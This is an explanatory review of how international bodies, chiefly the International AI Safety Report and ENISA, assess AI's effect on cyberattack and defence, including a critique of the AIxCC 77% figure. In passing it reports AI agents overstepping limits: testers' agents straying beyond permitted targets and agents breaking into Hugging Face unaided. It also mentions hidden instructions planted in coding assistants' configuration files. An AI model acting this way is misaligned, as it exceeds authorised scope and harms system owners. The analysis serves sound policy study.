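# International assessments of AI's effect on cyber attack and defence

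## What the assessments try to judge, and from what evidence

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can read and write software, which helps both people who break into computer systems and people who protect them. Governments, companies and international bodies have tried to judge which side gains more. The answer affects who should have access to the most capable current models, known as frontier models, and how quickly organisations must learn to repair their software.

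The main international judgements come from very different bodies. The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and requested by the governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, supports EU institutions and member states. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the World Economic Forum is a business forum whose members are large companies. The United Nations, to which almost every state belongs, has its own scientific panel on AI. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a statement on the subject in June 2026.

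### The stages of an attack and the work of defence

An attack on a computer network is a sequence of tasks, and AI may help a great deal with some and hardly at all with others. Attackers first choose a target and learn what software it runs and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. They then look for a vulnerability, which is an exploitable flaw in software or configuration, and build an exploit, which is a working method of using that flaw. They get in with the exploit, or with a stolen password or deceptive email if that is easier. The first machine they reach usually isn't the one they want, so they collect passwords, gain higher permissions and move through the network. Finally, they copy data out, encrypt it for ransom or destroy it.

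Specialists divide this sequence more finely. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, uses a chain of seven stages devised by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for a Washington think tank, uses the fourteen stages of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Withers calls cyberattacks "tactically fast but operationally slow" because the malicious code runs in seconds, while a sophisticated operation can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour. An AI system that shortens the preparation therefore has a greater effect than one that makes the code run faster.

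Defenders have tasks that correspond to each part of the sequence. They search their own software for flaws before attackers do and patch what they find. They monitor the network for signs of an intruder, such as unusual logins or traffic to unknown machines. When they find an intruder, they isolate the affected computers and restore the damaged data.

Much of the later argument depends on patching, which takes several steps. Someone must first confirm that a reported flaw is real. The software's maker then writes, tests and publishes a fix, usually with an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (a CVE). Each customer still has to install the fix, often after testing it, since a bad update can halt a hospital or a factory. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) estimates that the whole process takes weeks or months at best. ENISA (2026) says the main delay is now procedural, because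 the committees that approve changes to an organisation's systems cannot decide within minutes. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of a US policy institute, likewise says that the limits are checking reports, the capacity of software maintainers and users' ability to absorb patches. A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker changed. The time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure, or its fix, and its first use in an attack, and it is negative when the attack comes first.

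The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a US expert consultation, gives two reasons for the common view that all this favours the attacker. An attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must secure every entry point, and AI can speed up searching and probing more easily than work that needs coordination between teams. The first reason applies best to the moment of entry. After that, an intruder must stay unnoticed through every later stage, because a defender who notices once can end the operation. Defenders can also share tools and warnings openly, which Withers points out is often not an option for people who must work in secret.

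### Uplift and the offence-defence balance

Uplift is how much more a person or group can do in cyber operations with an AI system than without it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) distinguished several forms of uplift: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack richer and better-defended victims. A criminal who sends ten times as many crude emails and a skilled team that can now break into a bank's systems have both gained uplift, but they call for different defences.

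The offence-defence balance concerns whether a change makes attacking easier relative to defending, or the reverse. The term comes from military studies, where, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains, it refers to the investment each side needs to win. The balance differs between pairs of opponents. For example, the same change may make a village clinic easier for a gang to attack and a bank harder.

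A hypothetical example shows why knowing that AI helps attackers is not enough to tell whether it favours attack or defence. Suppose a widely used program contains one flaw. Attackers need 100 days to find it and build an exploit. Defenders, who have the program's source code, need 60 days to find it and another 30 to patch it everywhere. AI then makes finding the flaw and building an exploit ten times faster.

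| Invented case | Attackers have an exploit | Defenders have patched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Day 100 | Day 90 (60 + 30) | Patched 10 days before the exploit exists |
| Both sides ten times faster, patching unchanged | Day 10 | Day 36 (6 + 30) | Open to attack for 26 days |
| Both sides ten times faster, patching included | Day 10 | Day 9 (6 + 3) | Patched 1 day before the exploit exists |

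AI helps the attackers equally in both cases where it is used, but the defenders lose the race in one and win it in the other. If the maker had used the faster search before releasing the program, there would have been no flaw and no race. A study that measured only the attackers would not distinguish these situations.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models defenders who face a stream of flaws, as real defenders do. In one version of the model, new flaws appear at a rate γ, defenders discover each flaw at a rate δ and patch at a rate μ, and attackers gather around any flaw that remains open. The number of attackers grows at a rate λ − θ, where λ is the rate at which each attacker draws in another and θ is the rate at which attackers use the flaw and leave. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if λ − θ is smaller than both δ and μ −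 γ, the patching capacity left after dealing with new flaws. Beyond that limit, a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attackers that the average has no bound. When AI was scaled up by the same factor on both sides, patching kept pace but discovery did not, and the system crossed the limit. Discovery was therefore the slow step in this model, whereas patching was the slow step in the table above. Which step is slow depends on the rates, which are assumptions in this model.

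### Capability evaluations

No widely accepted method exists for measuring what AI can do in cyber operations, as the National Academies observe, so the assessments combine different kinds of evidence. One kind is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do in controlled conditions. Testers may set the model written questions, or "capture-the-flag" puzzles in which it must break into a small system to recover a hidden piece of text. More demanding tests use a cyber range, a simulated network with many machines. These tests can give warning before any attacker has used a model, and repeating them on successive models shows a trend. Policymakers also use the results. A plan on the website of the Council of the EU relies on UK tests in which the length of the tasks that models complete unaided has been doubling over a period of months.

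Test scores are limited evidence of what a model could do in a real attack. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most evaluations examine isolated skills, and success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker cannot see. Scores will also be too high if the model saw the test questions during training, and too low if testers give it poor tools or instructions.

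A score for a model working alone does not measure uplift, which requires a comparison between people with the model and people without it. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison among 40 people, matched in pairs by their experience of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). One member of each pair was given an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, and everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. Those with the agent made 15.3 valid findings on average, against 5.6 for those without, and 65% of them got into the internal network, against 15%. The agent alone made 22 findings but never got into the internal network. The gain was uneven, and the highest individual score went to someone without AI. Of the 20 testers with the agent, 15 strayed outside the targets they had permission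 to attack, compared with 2 of the 20 without it.

This is good evidence of uplift to people with some experience, but it is not evidence of whether AI favours attack or defence, because Yu and colleagues did not ask a second group to defend the network with the same agent.

### Incident data

Incident data are records of actual attacks, gathered from victims, governments, security firms or the press. Only these data can show that attackers are using AI in real attacks and succeeding with it. Cosandal and colleagues, for example, cite a reported 2026 campaign in which an attacker set hundreds of AI agents to work on newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a printer management program. The agents first broke into a system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

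Such records arrive late and are incomplete, partly because many victims never notice an attack or don't report it. AI companies can watch for misuse of their own services, but they can't see what attackers do with open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Bengio and colleagues note that even a clear rise in recorded attacks could come from AI or simply from better detection.

Two figures from 2026 measure different things. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, a post by CERT-EU, the team that helps to protect the EU's own institutions, cites a Google estimate that the mean time to exploit has fallen to minus seven days. The Next Web reported that the security firm VulnCheck had logged 495 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year and judged the importance of AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence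 available today". The figures are compatible because the mean measures how early attackers exploit the flaws they use, while the count measures how many flaws they use. A few very early attacks can pull the mean down. Neither figure isolates AI's contribution. VulnCheck's count ends in June, so it cannot show what attackers did with the record 622 flaws that Microsoft fixed in July.

### Expert judgement

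Where test results and records are lacking, the assessments rely on expert judgement. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change one type of attack, let them discuss their differences and then asked again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks and the damage than about the chance of success. They also disagreed more when the AI was assumed to master harder tasks. The researchers advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

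Surveys reach more people, but their results depend heavily on the question. In one survey that Cybersecurity Dive reported, more than 80% of the experts thought AI "very likely" to improve every defensive task on the list, and 57% said it was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. These answers are consistent because AI can help defenders while helping attackers more.

Intelligence agencies add judgements based partly on secret material. They may know of operations that no victim has reported, which matters because public accounts tend to lag behind what states can do. Withers expects a smaller lag for AI than for earlier technologies, because private companies have led its development. Readers of an intelligence statement, however, cannot examine most of the evidence behind it.

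### What many countries might do to a judgement

A multinational assessment may well be more careful than one from a single government or company. Firms that sell AI models have an interest in how powerful and safe the models appear, and firms that sell protection gain from alarm. Review by many outsiders can correct for this. More than 30 writers work on the *International AI Safety Report*, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. But few international bodies run large testing programmes or collect their own intelligence. If they all rely on the same company disclosures and national tests, additional reviewers improve the interpretation of the evidence but do not provide more of it.

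Review also takes time. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication, and frontier models can change a lot in that time. Multinational work can go faster. ENISA had an internal draft of its note on frontier AI on 4 May 2026, took it through two networks of national authorities and its own management board, and made the last edits on 18 and 19 June.

A further risk is that governments that accuse one another of hacking may agree only on bland wording that offends none of them. The risk is smaller when national nominees advise and independent writers decide, as with Bengio and colleagues. It is an open question whether international drafting has produced sounder judgements about AI and cyberattacks, or only later and vaguer ones.

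## The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* covers many risks from general-purpose AI, including biological weapons and job losses. In the 2026 edition, cyberattacks take up seven of the roughly 150 pages before the references. Yoshua Bengio's teams have assessed the subject three times since January 2025, so readers can see how a multinational judgement changed as new evidence came in.

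### How the writers work

An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024, after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Two shorter "key updates" titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* followed later that year. The October update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered capabilities and risks, and the November update (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. The second full edition was published on 3 February 2026, the same month as a summit in India.

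The UK government commissioned the report and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026). The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff at that institute and five at Mila, the Quebec AI institute to which Bengio belongs. The UK institute also tests frontier models, so most of the secretariat works at one of the main producers of evidence, although the secretariat provides only operational support.

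Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text. The "over 100 experts" in most descriptions of the report include advisers and panel members as well as the writers. The panel gives only technical feedback, which the writers adopt "where appropriate". Eighteen companies also reviewed the 2026 draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None was a Chinese developer, although the Chinese company Zhipu had reviewed the previous edition.

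The International AI Safety Report also has a rule against making specific policy recommendations. Its cyber section comes close to making them when it advises policymakers to encourage rapid response, support open research where it helps defence, and limit the spread of offensive capabilities, but this advice is too general to commit anyone to a law or a budget.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, scientists write the long reports, but government delegates must agree to every line of each summary for policymakers. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. However, a delegation can also hold out for softer wording.

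No government has such a veto over Bengio's report. China nominated a panel member for both editions, and the 2026 edition still lists the active use of AI by state-sponsored attackers among its main cyber findings. However, its cyber section names no country as an attacker and does not explain why. The omission may reflect the difficulty of attributing attacks as much as diplomacy. The drawback of the report's independence is that the governments that nominated experts have not agreed to anything in it, and a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any of them.

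### The governments behind the 2026 edition

The panel consists of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is often described as "over 30 countries and international organisations", a figure that includes the three organisations. The 29 nations include China, India, Brazil, Japan, Kenya, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the larger EU states. Russia is not on the 2025 or 2026 list.

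The United States, the missing thirtieth country, had a Commerce Department official on the panel in January 2025. It is the only country from that panel that did not return for the second edition. Bengio has confirmed that the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The department has not publicly said why.

The US absence probably had little practical effect on the cyber section, because panel members only advise and researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon were still among the writers. The report mainly lost authority, since the country where most of the leading AI companies are based no longer supports the process. Four months later the United States joined the Five Eyes statement on AI's role in cyberattacks, so its absence does not show that it doubts that role.

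### How the judgements changed

The three publications can be compared on how much of an attack AI can carry out alone, how much attackers use it, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No published system had broken into a real network unaided | AI remained weak at whole attacks without human guidance | AI automated more parts of attacks, but nobody had reported a fully autonomous one |
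| Real-world use | Attackers were "beginning to use" AI | State-linked and criminal groups were "actively using" it, according to AI companies | There was "strong evidence" of active use by both |
| Who gains | Unclear, with attackers likely to gain only under specific conditions | Unclear, with an argument for each side | Uncertain, and partly dependent on policy choices |

The January 2025 edition described "growing but currently limited risks". AI could handle cyber tasks of low and medium complexity, but models without guidance failed at every capture-the-flag puzzle that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Breaking into a live network was harder still, because an attacker knows little about the inside of the target, has to change plans as information comes in, and can ruin the attempt with a single wrong character.

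By October, AI systems were competing with top human teams in hacking contests. Bengio and colleagues still saw significant weaknesses when a model had to carry out a full attack alone, so they named people working with AI as the main near-term threat. In February 2026 they added a real intrusion in which people had stepped in only at critical decision points. They still thought human involvement was necessary, though people were doing less of the work.

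The International AI Safety Report's wording changed most on attackers' real-world use of AI. In January 2025, it said state-sponsored groups had "reportedly" used AI to translate technical papers, study publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and debug their scripts. A year later, it treated active use by states and criminals as well established. Most of the new evidence came from AI companies that had looked for misuse of their own models.

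The report's conclusion about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more has hardly changed, but its reasoning has. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report judged AI likely to favour attackers only if it automated tasks needed for attack but not the corresponding defences, or if attackers had access to the best AI while some defenders did not. It gave reasons to expect some of both, citing constraints that defenders face and attackers do not. Small firms might not be able to afford AI-based defences, hospitals run a mix of old equipment on limited security budgets, and operators of electricity substations must follow strict rules before they adopt anything new.

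The same edition described a dangerous transition period. Developers may use AI to check new code before release, but much of the code already in use predates such tools. Attackers can search that older code for flaws immediately, while its owners must test each patch before installing it. The report's example was Heartbleed, a flaw that continued to expose systems for weeks after a patch was available.

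In October the report replaced this analysis with the general arguments that an attacker needs only one flaw and that every step of an attack gives defenders a chance to detect it. The February 2026 edition leaves out both the two conditions and the transition period. It says instead that the balance depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards, which is true but gives readers less to check. The January 2025 edition's headline verdict of "unclear" obscured what amounted to a forecast that attackers would have a temporary advantage wherever patching stayed slow, as in the invented case above, where faster searching left defenders exposed for 26 days.

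### The claims of the 2026 cyber section

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report distinguished between tasks in which AI can assist a person and tasks it can execute alone. The trade publication TechInformed focused its account of the report on this distinction. AI could assist at several stages of an attack, with the strongest evidence for finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. Google's AI agent Big Sleep had helped find a critical flaw in a widely used database engine, of a type that can let an attacker take control of a computer.

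Scores had also risen on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. CyberGym requires models to trigger known flaws in real software, and Cybench consists of professional capture-the-flag puzzles. HonestCyberEval tests whether a model can exploit software automatically. CyberSOCEval tests the defensive skill of analysing how malware behaved when run in isolation.

The International AI Safety Report drew only limited conclusions from these results because progress was uneven. One system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional one. Models did well at finding flaws in public code because they had large training datasets. They lacked other abilities, including the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption.

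The report was similarly cautious about malware that uses AI while it runs. Security researchers had found experimental programs that request new code from an AI service to evade antivirus software. Bengio and colleagues gave two practical reasons to doubt their importance. The AI provider can suspend the attacker's account, which disables the malware, and models were too large to hide inside the malware. The second reason could weaken as smaller models improve.

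**Use by criminals and states.** The International AI Safety Report expresses little doubt that attackers use AI, but it leaves open whether AI has made attacks larger or more severe overall, because trends have many causes. To address this, it includes a table showing the trend for each type of threat, the evidence of AI use, and an assessment of AI's part in the trend.

The International AI Safety Report judged AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing, since models are clearly able to write deceptive messages and several sources had seen attackers use them for this. AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords appeared limited and probably secondary to other factors, although some attackers would probably not have acted without it. The report found it unclear whether AI had helped attackers develop tools for attacks beyond their own level of skill. This last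 question directly concerns uplift, and incident data are less able to resolve it than the other two.

Some large numbers in this table are therefore easy to misuse. The volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%, but that is the total increase, not the part due to AI. An editor's note at the trade site ComplexDiscovery gives the figure without the accompanying judgement, so readers may well think it measures AI's effect.

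The section is also slightly inconsistent about the scale of attacks. Its key findings leave open whether AI has increased overall scale, but according to a later passage, AI is "contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale" and only its exact impact on frequency is unknown. The more cautious wording in the key findings fits the table better.

The International AI Safety Report says that underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware that lower the skill needed for an attack. This claim needed a hedge but has none. Both of its references carry an asterisk, which in this series marks work from AI companies or preprints with at least half their authors from such companies. The October update had cited a public body, the EU police agency Europol, which reported malicious language models on both the ordinary web and the dark web. Neither passage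 gives a number of buyers or a success rate. The sale of these tools shows that somebody expects customers, but beginners may still fail to do much with them.

The International AI Safety Report attributed AI agents' lack of autonomy in long attacks to the mistakes they make. In research settings, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and could not recover from simple errors without human help. A long attack gives them many chances to make such mistakes. The best real-world example of autonomy was an intrusion that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which its models did 80–90% of the work.

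The International AI Safety Report mixes the claim that AI "cannot yet" execute attacks autonomously with the claim that nobody had reported such an attack. The second claim is safer, given the gaps in incident data. The first also depends on how well testers had drawn out the models' abilities. The report noted that outside researchers had reportedly revealed greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests had shown, by giving the models better supporting software.

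An AI system that cannot complete an attack alone may still give a human attacker large uplift. The International AI Safety Report pointed out in January 2025 that benchmarks count a near miss as a failure, even where a person with moderate experience could finish the job. The experiment with penetration testers described earlier fits this, since the agent helped people enter a network that it could not enter alone.

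The International AI Safety Report called the offence-defence balance uncertain because the same AI abilities help both attackers and defenders. Besides finding flaws for defenders to patch, AI may eventually rewrite large amounts of old code to make it safer. Some developers had begun to restrict certain products to vetted organisations, which may give defenders a lead. But there was no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools. This slows defenders in critical sectors, who need reliable tools, while attackers can try a tool and discard it if it fails.

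The same dual use complicates prevention. AI companies can ban known attackers and screen requests for malicious code, except where attackers use open-weight models. But a model that refuses every question about hacking is of little help to people who defend networks. The International AI Safety Report did not estimate the combined effect of these factors, and its evidence would not have supported an estimate. Nearly all of that evidence concerned what attackers or models could do, and very little measured how much faster defenders had become at patching or detecting intruders.

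### The 77% figure

The executive summary of the 2026 edition supports its cyber finding with a single number. It states that an AI agent in one competition "identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software", but almost every part of that statement needs correcting.

The competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams had to build systems that used large language models to find and patch flaws in open-source software, without help from human players during the scored rounds. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 42 teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024 and seven reached the final a year later.

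The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs written in C and Java. The final covered 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a system could earn points by submitting an input that crashed the program, as proof that a flaw was real, or a patch that repaired the flaw. It could also earn points by assessing a report of a possible flaw or grouping related submissions. Some tasks required a search of an entire program, and others concerned a program with a set of recent changes. The scoring favoured fast patches and accurate submissions.

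Because the contest organisers planted flaws in the programs, they could calculate what percentage of them the AI systems found. This can't be done for a real program, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws it contains. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70. A review later reduced it to 63, according to an editor's note on the page, and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* carries the same correction. The number of flaws found did not change, so the success rate went up.

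| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025, first count | Final, 2025, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found by all teams together | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by all teams together | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

In the final, the teams patched 43 of the 54 flaws they identified, or 80%. DARPA's text gives this share as 68%, which is the share of all planted flaws that they patched.

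The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. They found one in the semifinal, in the database program SQLite3 (DARPA, 2024). In the final they found 18 and produced patches for 11, and every team found at least one. These discoveries are better evidence than the planted flaws that the systems work on real software, but a detection rate can't be calculated because the total number of real flaws is unknown.

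The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses the uncorrected 77%, which understates the result. Its executive summary and cyber section both credit the result to a single agent, but the 54 discoveries are the combined total of seven teams. The cyber section mentions that the flaws were planted, but the executive summary does not.

The key findings at the head of that section contain another mistake. They state that the agent placed in the top 5% of more than 400 teams, most of them human. The AI Cyber Challenge had far fewer teams in each round, and all of the finalists' entries were automatic. The ranking probably comes from a different competition.

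The January 2025 edition includes a similar number, which adds to the risk of confusion but does describe a single model. It reported that OpenAI's o1 had detected 79% of vulnerabilities on tasks from the same challenge, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, released four months earlier.

The October 2025 update described the final more accurately than the later, more heavily reviewed edition. It also credited one system, but it called the flaws "synthetic" and gave the share patched as well as the share found. Dozens of specialists reviewed the later edition but missed errors that a comparison with DARPA's announcement would have exposed, perhaps because each had about 150 pages to read and the sentence seemed plausible.

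Press accounts added mistakes of their own. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) gave the 54 flaws found and the 43 patched, but its wording seems to apply the 77% to the patches. ComplexDiscovery, summarising the 2026 edition, presented the result of one contest with planted flaws as a general rate of discovery, writing that AI systems "now discover 77% of software vulnerabilities in competitive settings".

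Even with the correct figures, the contest is weak evidence about whether attackers or defenders gain more, because it mainly tested defensive work. The systems earned points for repairs and could read the source code, which attackers of commercial software usually cannot do. The contest is good evidence that AI can make it cheap to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The average cost was about $152 per task, and teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average.

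However, no team played the attacker, and no hospital had to test and install a patch. The finalists also had to release their systems as open-source software, so attackers can use the systems' search capabilities too. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of the contest that looks beyond the final scores, identifies technical advances and limitations left for future research.

### Findings that events have overtaken

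The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the current edition, uses evidence published before December 2025, including Anthropic's November 2025 report. By December 2026, its newest evidence was a year old.

The report's finding that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack no longer holds. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). No criminal had directed the agents, so the break-in is evidence of what AI can do alone but not of how attackers use it. The report's description of agents losing track during long attacks is also dated. In December 2026 OpenAI's models passed a test that the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI listed as the hardest UK cybersecurity test.

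The remark about encryption was out of date after about ten months. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #87*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not announce a working attack, but it is no longer reasonable to list cryptography among the areas where AI lacks the reasoning to make progress.

The cut-off explains all three of these cases, so the writers can hardly be blamed for them. It does not explain the errors about the AI Cyber Challenge, whose results had been public since August 2025, or excuse the unqualified statement that AI "cannot yet" carry out attacks autonomously.

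Other findings have held up better because they did not depend on what a particular model could do. AI's effect on the number of attacks is still hard to separate from better detection and other causes. Attackers can still use open-weight models without supervision, and defenders in critical sectors still have to test what they install. The January 2025 warning about old code and slow patching looks stronger now than it did then, because the search for flaws has sped up much more than the approval of patches.

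Bengio's team has already tried two remedies for the delay. The first edition was finished on 5 December 2024, before OpenAI announced its o3 model, so Bengio added a chair's note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written. The 2026 edition has no such note. The other remedy was the key updates, which Bengio introduced because the field was moving too fast for one publication a year.

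No further update on cyber risks appears to have followed in 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a page the department revised in June 2026, still counts only two updates since January 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, cites the February edition, accessed on 21 October. Policymakers who relied only on the series would not have learned about the break-in at Hugging Face or the weaknesses in cryptography.

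## ENISA's annual Threat Landscape reports

The *ENISA Threat Landscape* reports are based on actual attacks, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* relies mostly on tests of models and disclosures by AI companies. Every year, ENISA's analysts collect incidents that affected the European Union, sort them by type, victim and attacker, and publish the counts with a commentary. The October 2025 edition covers the year to June 2025, and the September 2026 edition covers the calendar year 2025.

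ENISA's Threat Landscape reports sort thousands of incidents, but their headline counts do not separate attacks that used AI from attacks that did not. The counts are therefore of little use for finding out whether AI has changed attacks in Europe. ENISA bases its statements about AI mainly on security companies' publications.

### How ENISA collects incidents

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analyses 4,875 incidents from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025. Most came from open sources, including news articles, security companies' blogs and attackers' own claims. EU member states and members of ENISA's Cyber Partnership Programme added anonymised information. National liaison officers and the EU's network of incident response teams gave feedback on the report.

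The analysts followed a method that ENISA (2025) had updated that August to make its threat reports more transparent and systematic. *ENISA Cybersecurity Threat Landscape Methodology* (Bortolaso, 2025) summarises it as a cycle of five steps: setting a direction, collecting data, analysing them, writing the report and gathering feedback. Repeating the same steps helps analysts handle incidents more consistently from year to year, but attacks that nobody reported are still missing from the data.

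Boutemeur and colleagues acknowledge that open sources and voluntary reports give an incomplete picture. Many of these sources describe the victim only as a private company or place the attack only in "Europe". The analysts could not assign 28.5% of the incidents to any sector. Where a victim worked in several sectors, they chose one or entered "unknown" to avoid inflating the threat.

Delays in disclosure further distort the picture. Ransomware gangs and groups that knock websites offline often announce their victims, so those attacks show up almost at once. Espionage campaigns typically become public between six months and more than four years later. A dataset that closes on the last day of its reporting period will therefore miss much of the recent work of state-backed spies, who are among the attackers best able to make serious use of AI.

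Boutemeur and colleagues also warn that more reports of a threat do not necessarily mean more attacks, because reporting follows the audience's interest. AI has been one of the subjects that interest that audience most, so an increase in articles about AI-assisted attacks is weak evidence that such attacks are increasing at the same pace.

Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, made up 76.7% of the incidents. Hacktivists, who attack for political reasons, carried out most of them, with very low impact overall. Intrusions, in which attackers break into a system, made up 17.8%, or roughly 870 incidents. Most questions about how much AI helps attackers concern intrusions.

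### AI in the two editions

The 2025 edition has a section on AI, headed "Predictable use of AI", that fills less than two of its 87 numbered pages. In it, Boutemeur and colleagues describe attackers who mostly used ordinary consumer tools to improve what they were already doing, and who had not gained breakthrough capabilities from them. The section suggests a smaller role for AI than the executive summary, which calls AI "a defining element of the threat landscape".

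Much of this use involved deception. Criminals wrote phishing emails with language models and used faked voices and video to impersonate people. Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, used AI to create convincing LinkedIn profiles and to communicate with the organisations it was targeting. Other groups wrote malware with AI, or used models such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, whose makers had removed or trained away the usual safeguards. Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT mainly as research assistants, but also to scout targets and evade detection.

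Boutemeur and colleagues were most concerned about criminal AI systems, such as Xanthorox AI, that run on the attackers' own servers, where no AI company can suspend an account. They first present the "emergence" of such systems since early 2025 as a fact, but a paragraph later they write that the systems are only "allegedly" stand-alone and "likely" indicate a trend. The more careful wording fits the evidence better, since they cite only one web page for Xanthorox.

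The section also covers attacks that exploit people's interest in AI or weaknesses in AI products. Criminals set up fake websites for tools such as Kling AI and DeepSeek to spread malware. Others planted malicious code in shared machine learning models and software packages. Researchers showed how an attacker could hide instructions in the configuration files that AI coding assistants read. These are real security problems, but they do not show that AI makes attackers more capable, since a gang that hides malware in a fake AI program may not have used AI.

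In the outlook, Boutemeur and colleagues predicted that AI would speed up "offensive innovation", allowing attackers to prepare campaigns faster and deceive people more effectively. They gave no date or quantity to check the forecast against. The AI section does not cover what defenders were doing with the same tools, so it contains no judgement on the offence-defence balance.

The 2026 edition gives AI a less prominent place. ENISA (2026) reports in its executive summary that criminals, state-linked groups and organisers of information manipulation continued to integrate AI into their activities during 2025. The summary no longer calls AI "defining", and no heading in the table of contents mentions AI. In the accompanying press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, ENISA says it expects attackers to make more use of emerging AI models.

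That edition came out nine months after the end of the period it covers, so it does not include the attacks of 2026. ENISA addressed the newer models separately, in its July 2026 note and in a November report that Euronews covered in *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

### Why the counts cannot show AI's share

Boutemeur and colleagues break their dataset down by route of entry, type of incident, malware, outcome and attacker's motive. None of these breakdowns has an entry for AI. A separate chart of threat categories, led by mobile devices (42.4%) and web services (27.3%), has no entry for AI either.

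The analysts also labelled attackers' methods with codes from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. A targeted email with a malicious attachment, for example, gets the same code whether a human or a language model wrote it, because this code describes what the attacker did to the victim, not how the attacker prepared the email.

Neither the AI section of the 2025 edition nor the executive summary of the 2026 edition gives the number of incidents in which investigators established that attackers had used AI. The share is therefore unknown and may not be small. ENISA could not easily have supplied it, because a victim can save a deceptive email or a piece of ransomware but rarely learns how the attacker wrote it. AI companies can see the requests that attackers type into their services, which explains why the evidence on Chinese, Iranian and North Korean use comes from Google and OpenAI.

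The AI section relies on the sources in its footnotes rather than on the dataset. At least 28 of the 34 footnotes lead to the websites of security and technology companies, and only one leads to a public body, Europol. ENISA aims to be "industry and vendor agnostic", according to its *Cyber Threats* page. The section does draw on many competing firms, but these firms may still share an interest in making the threat look large.

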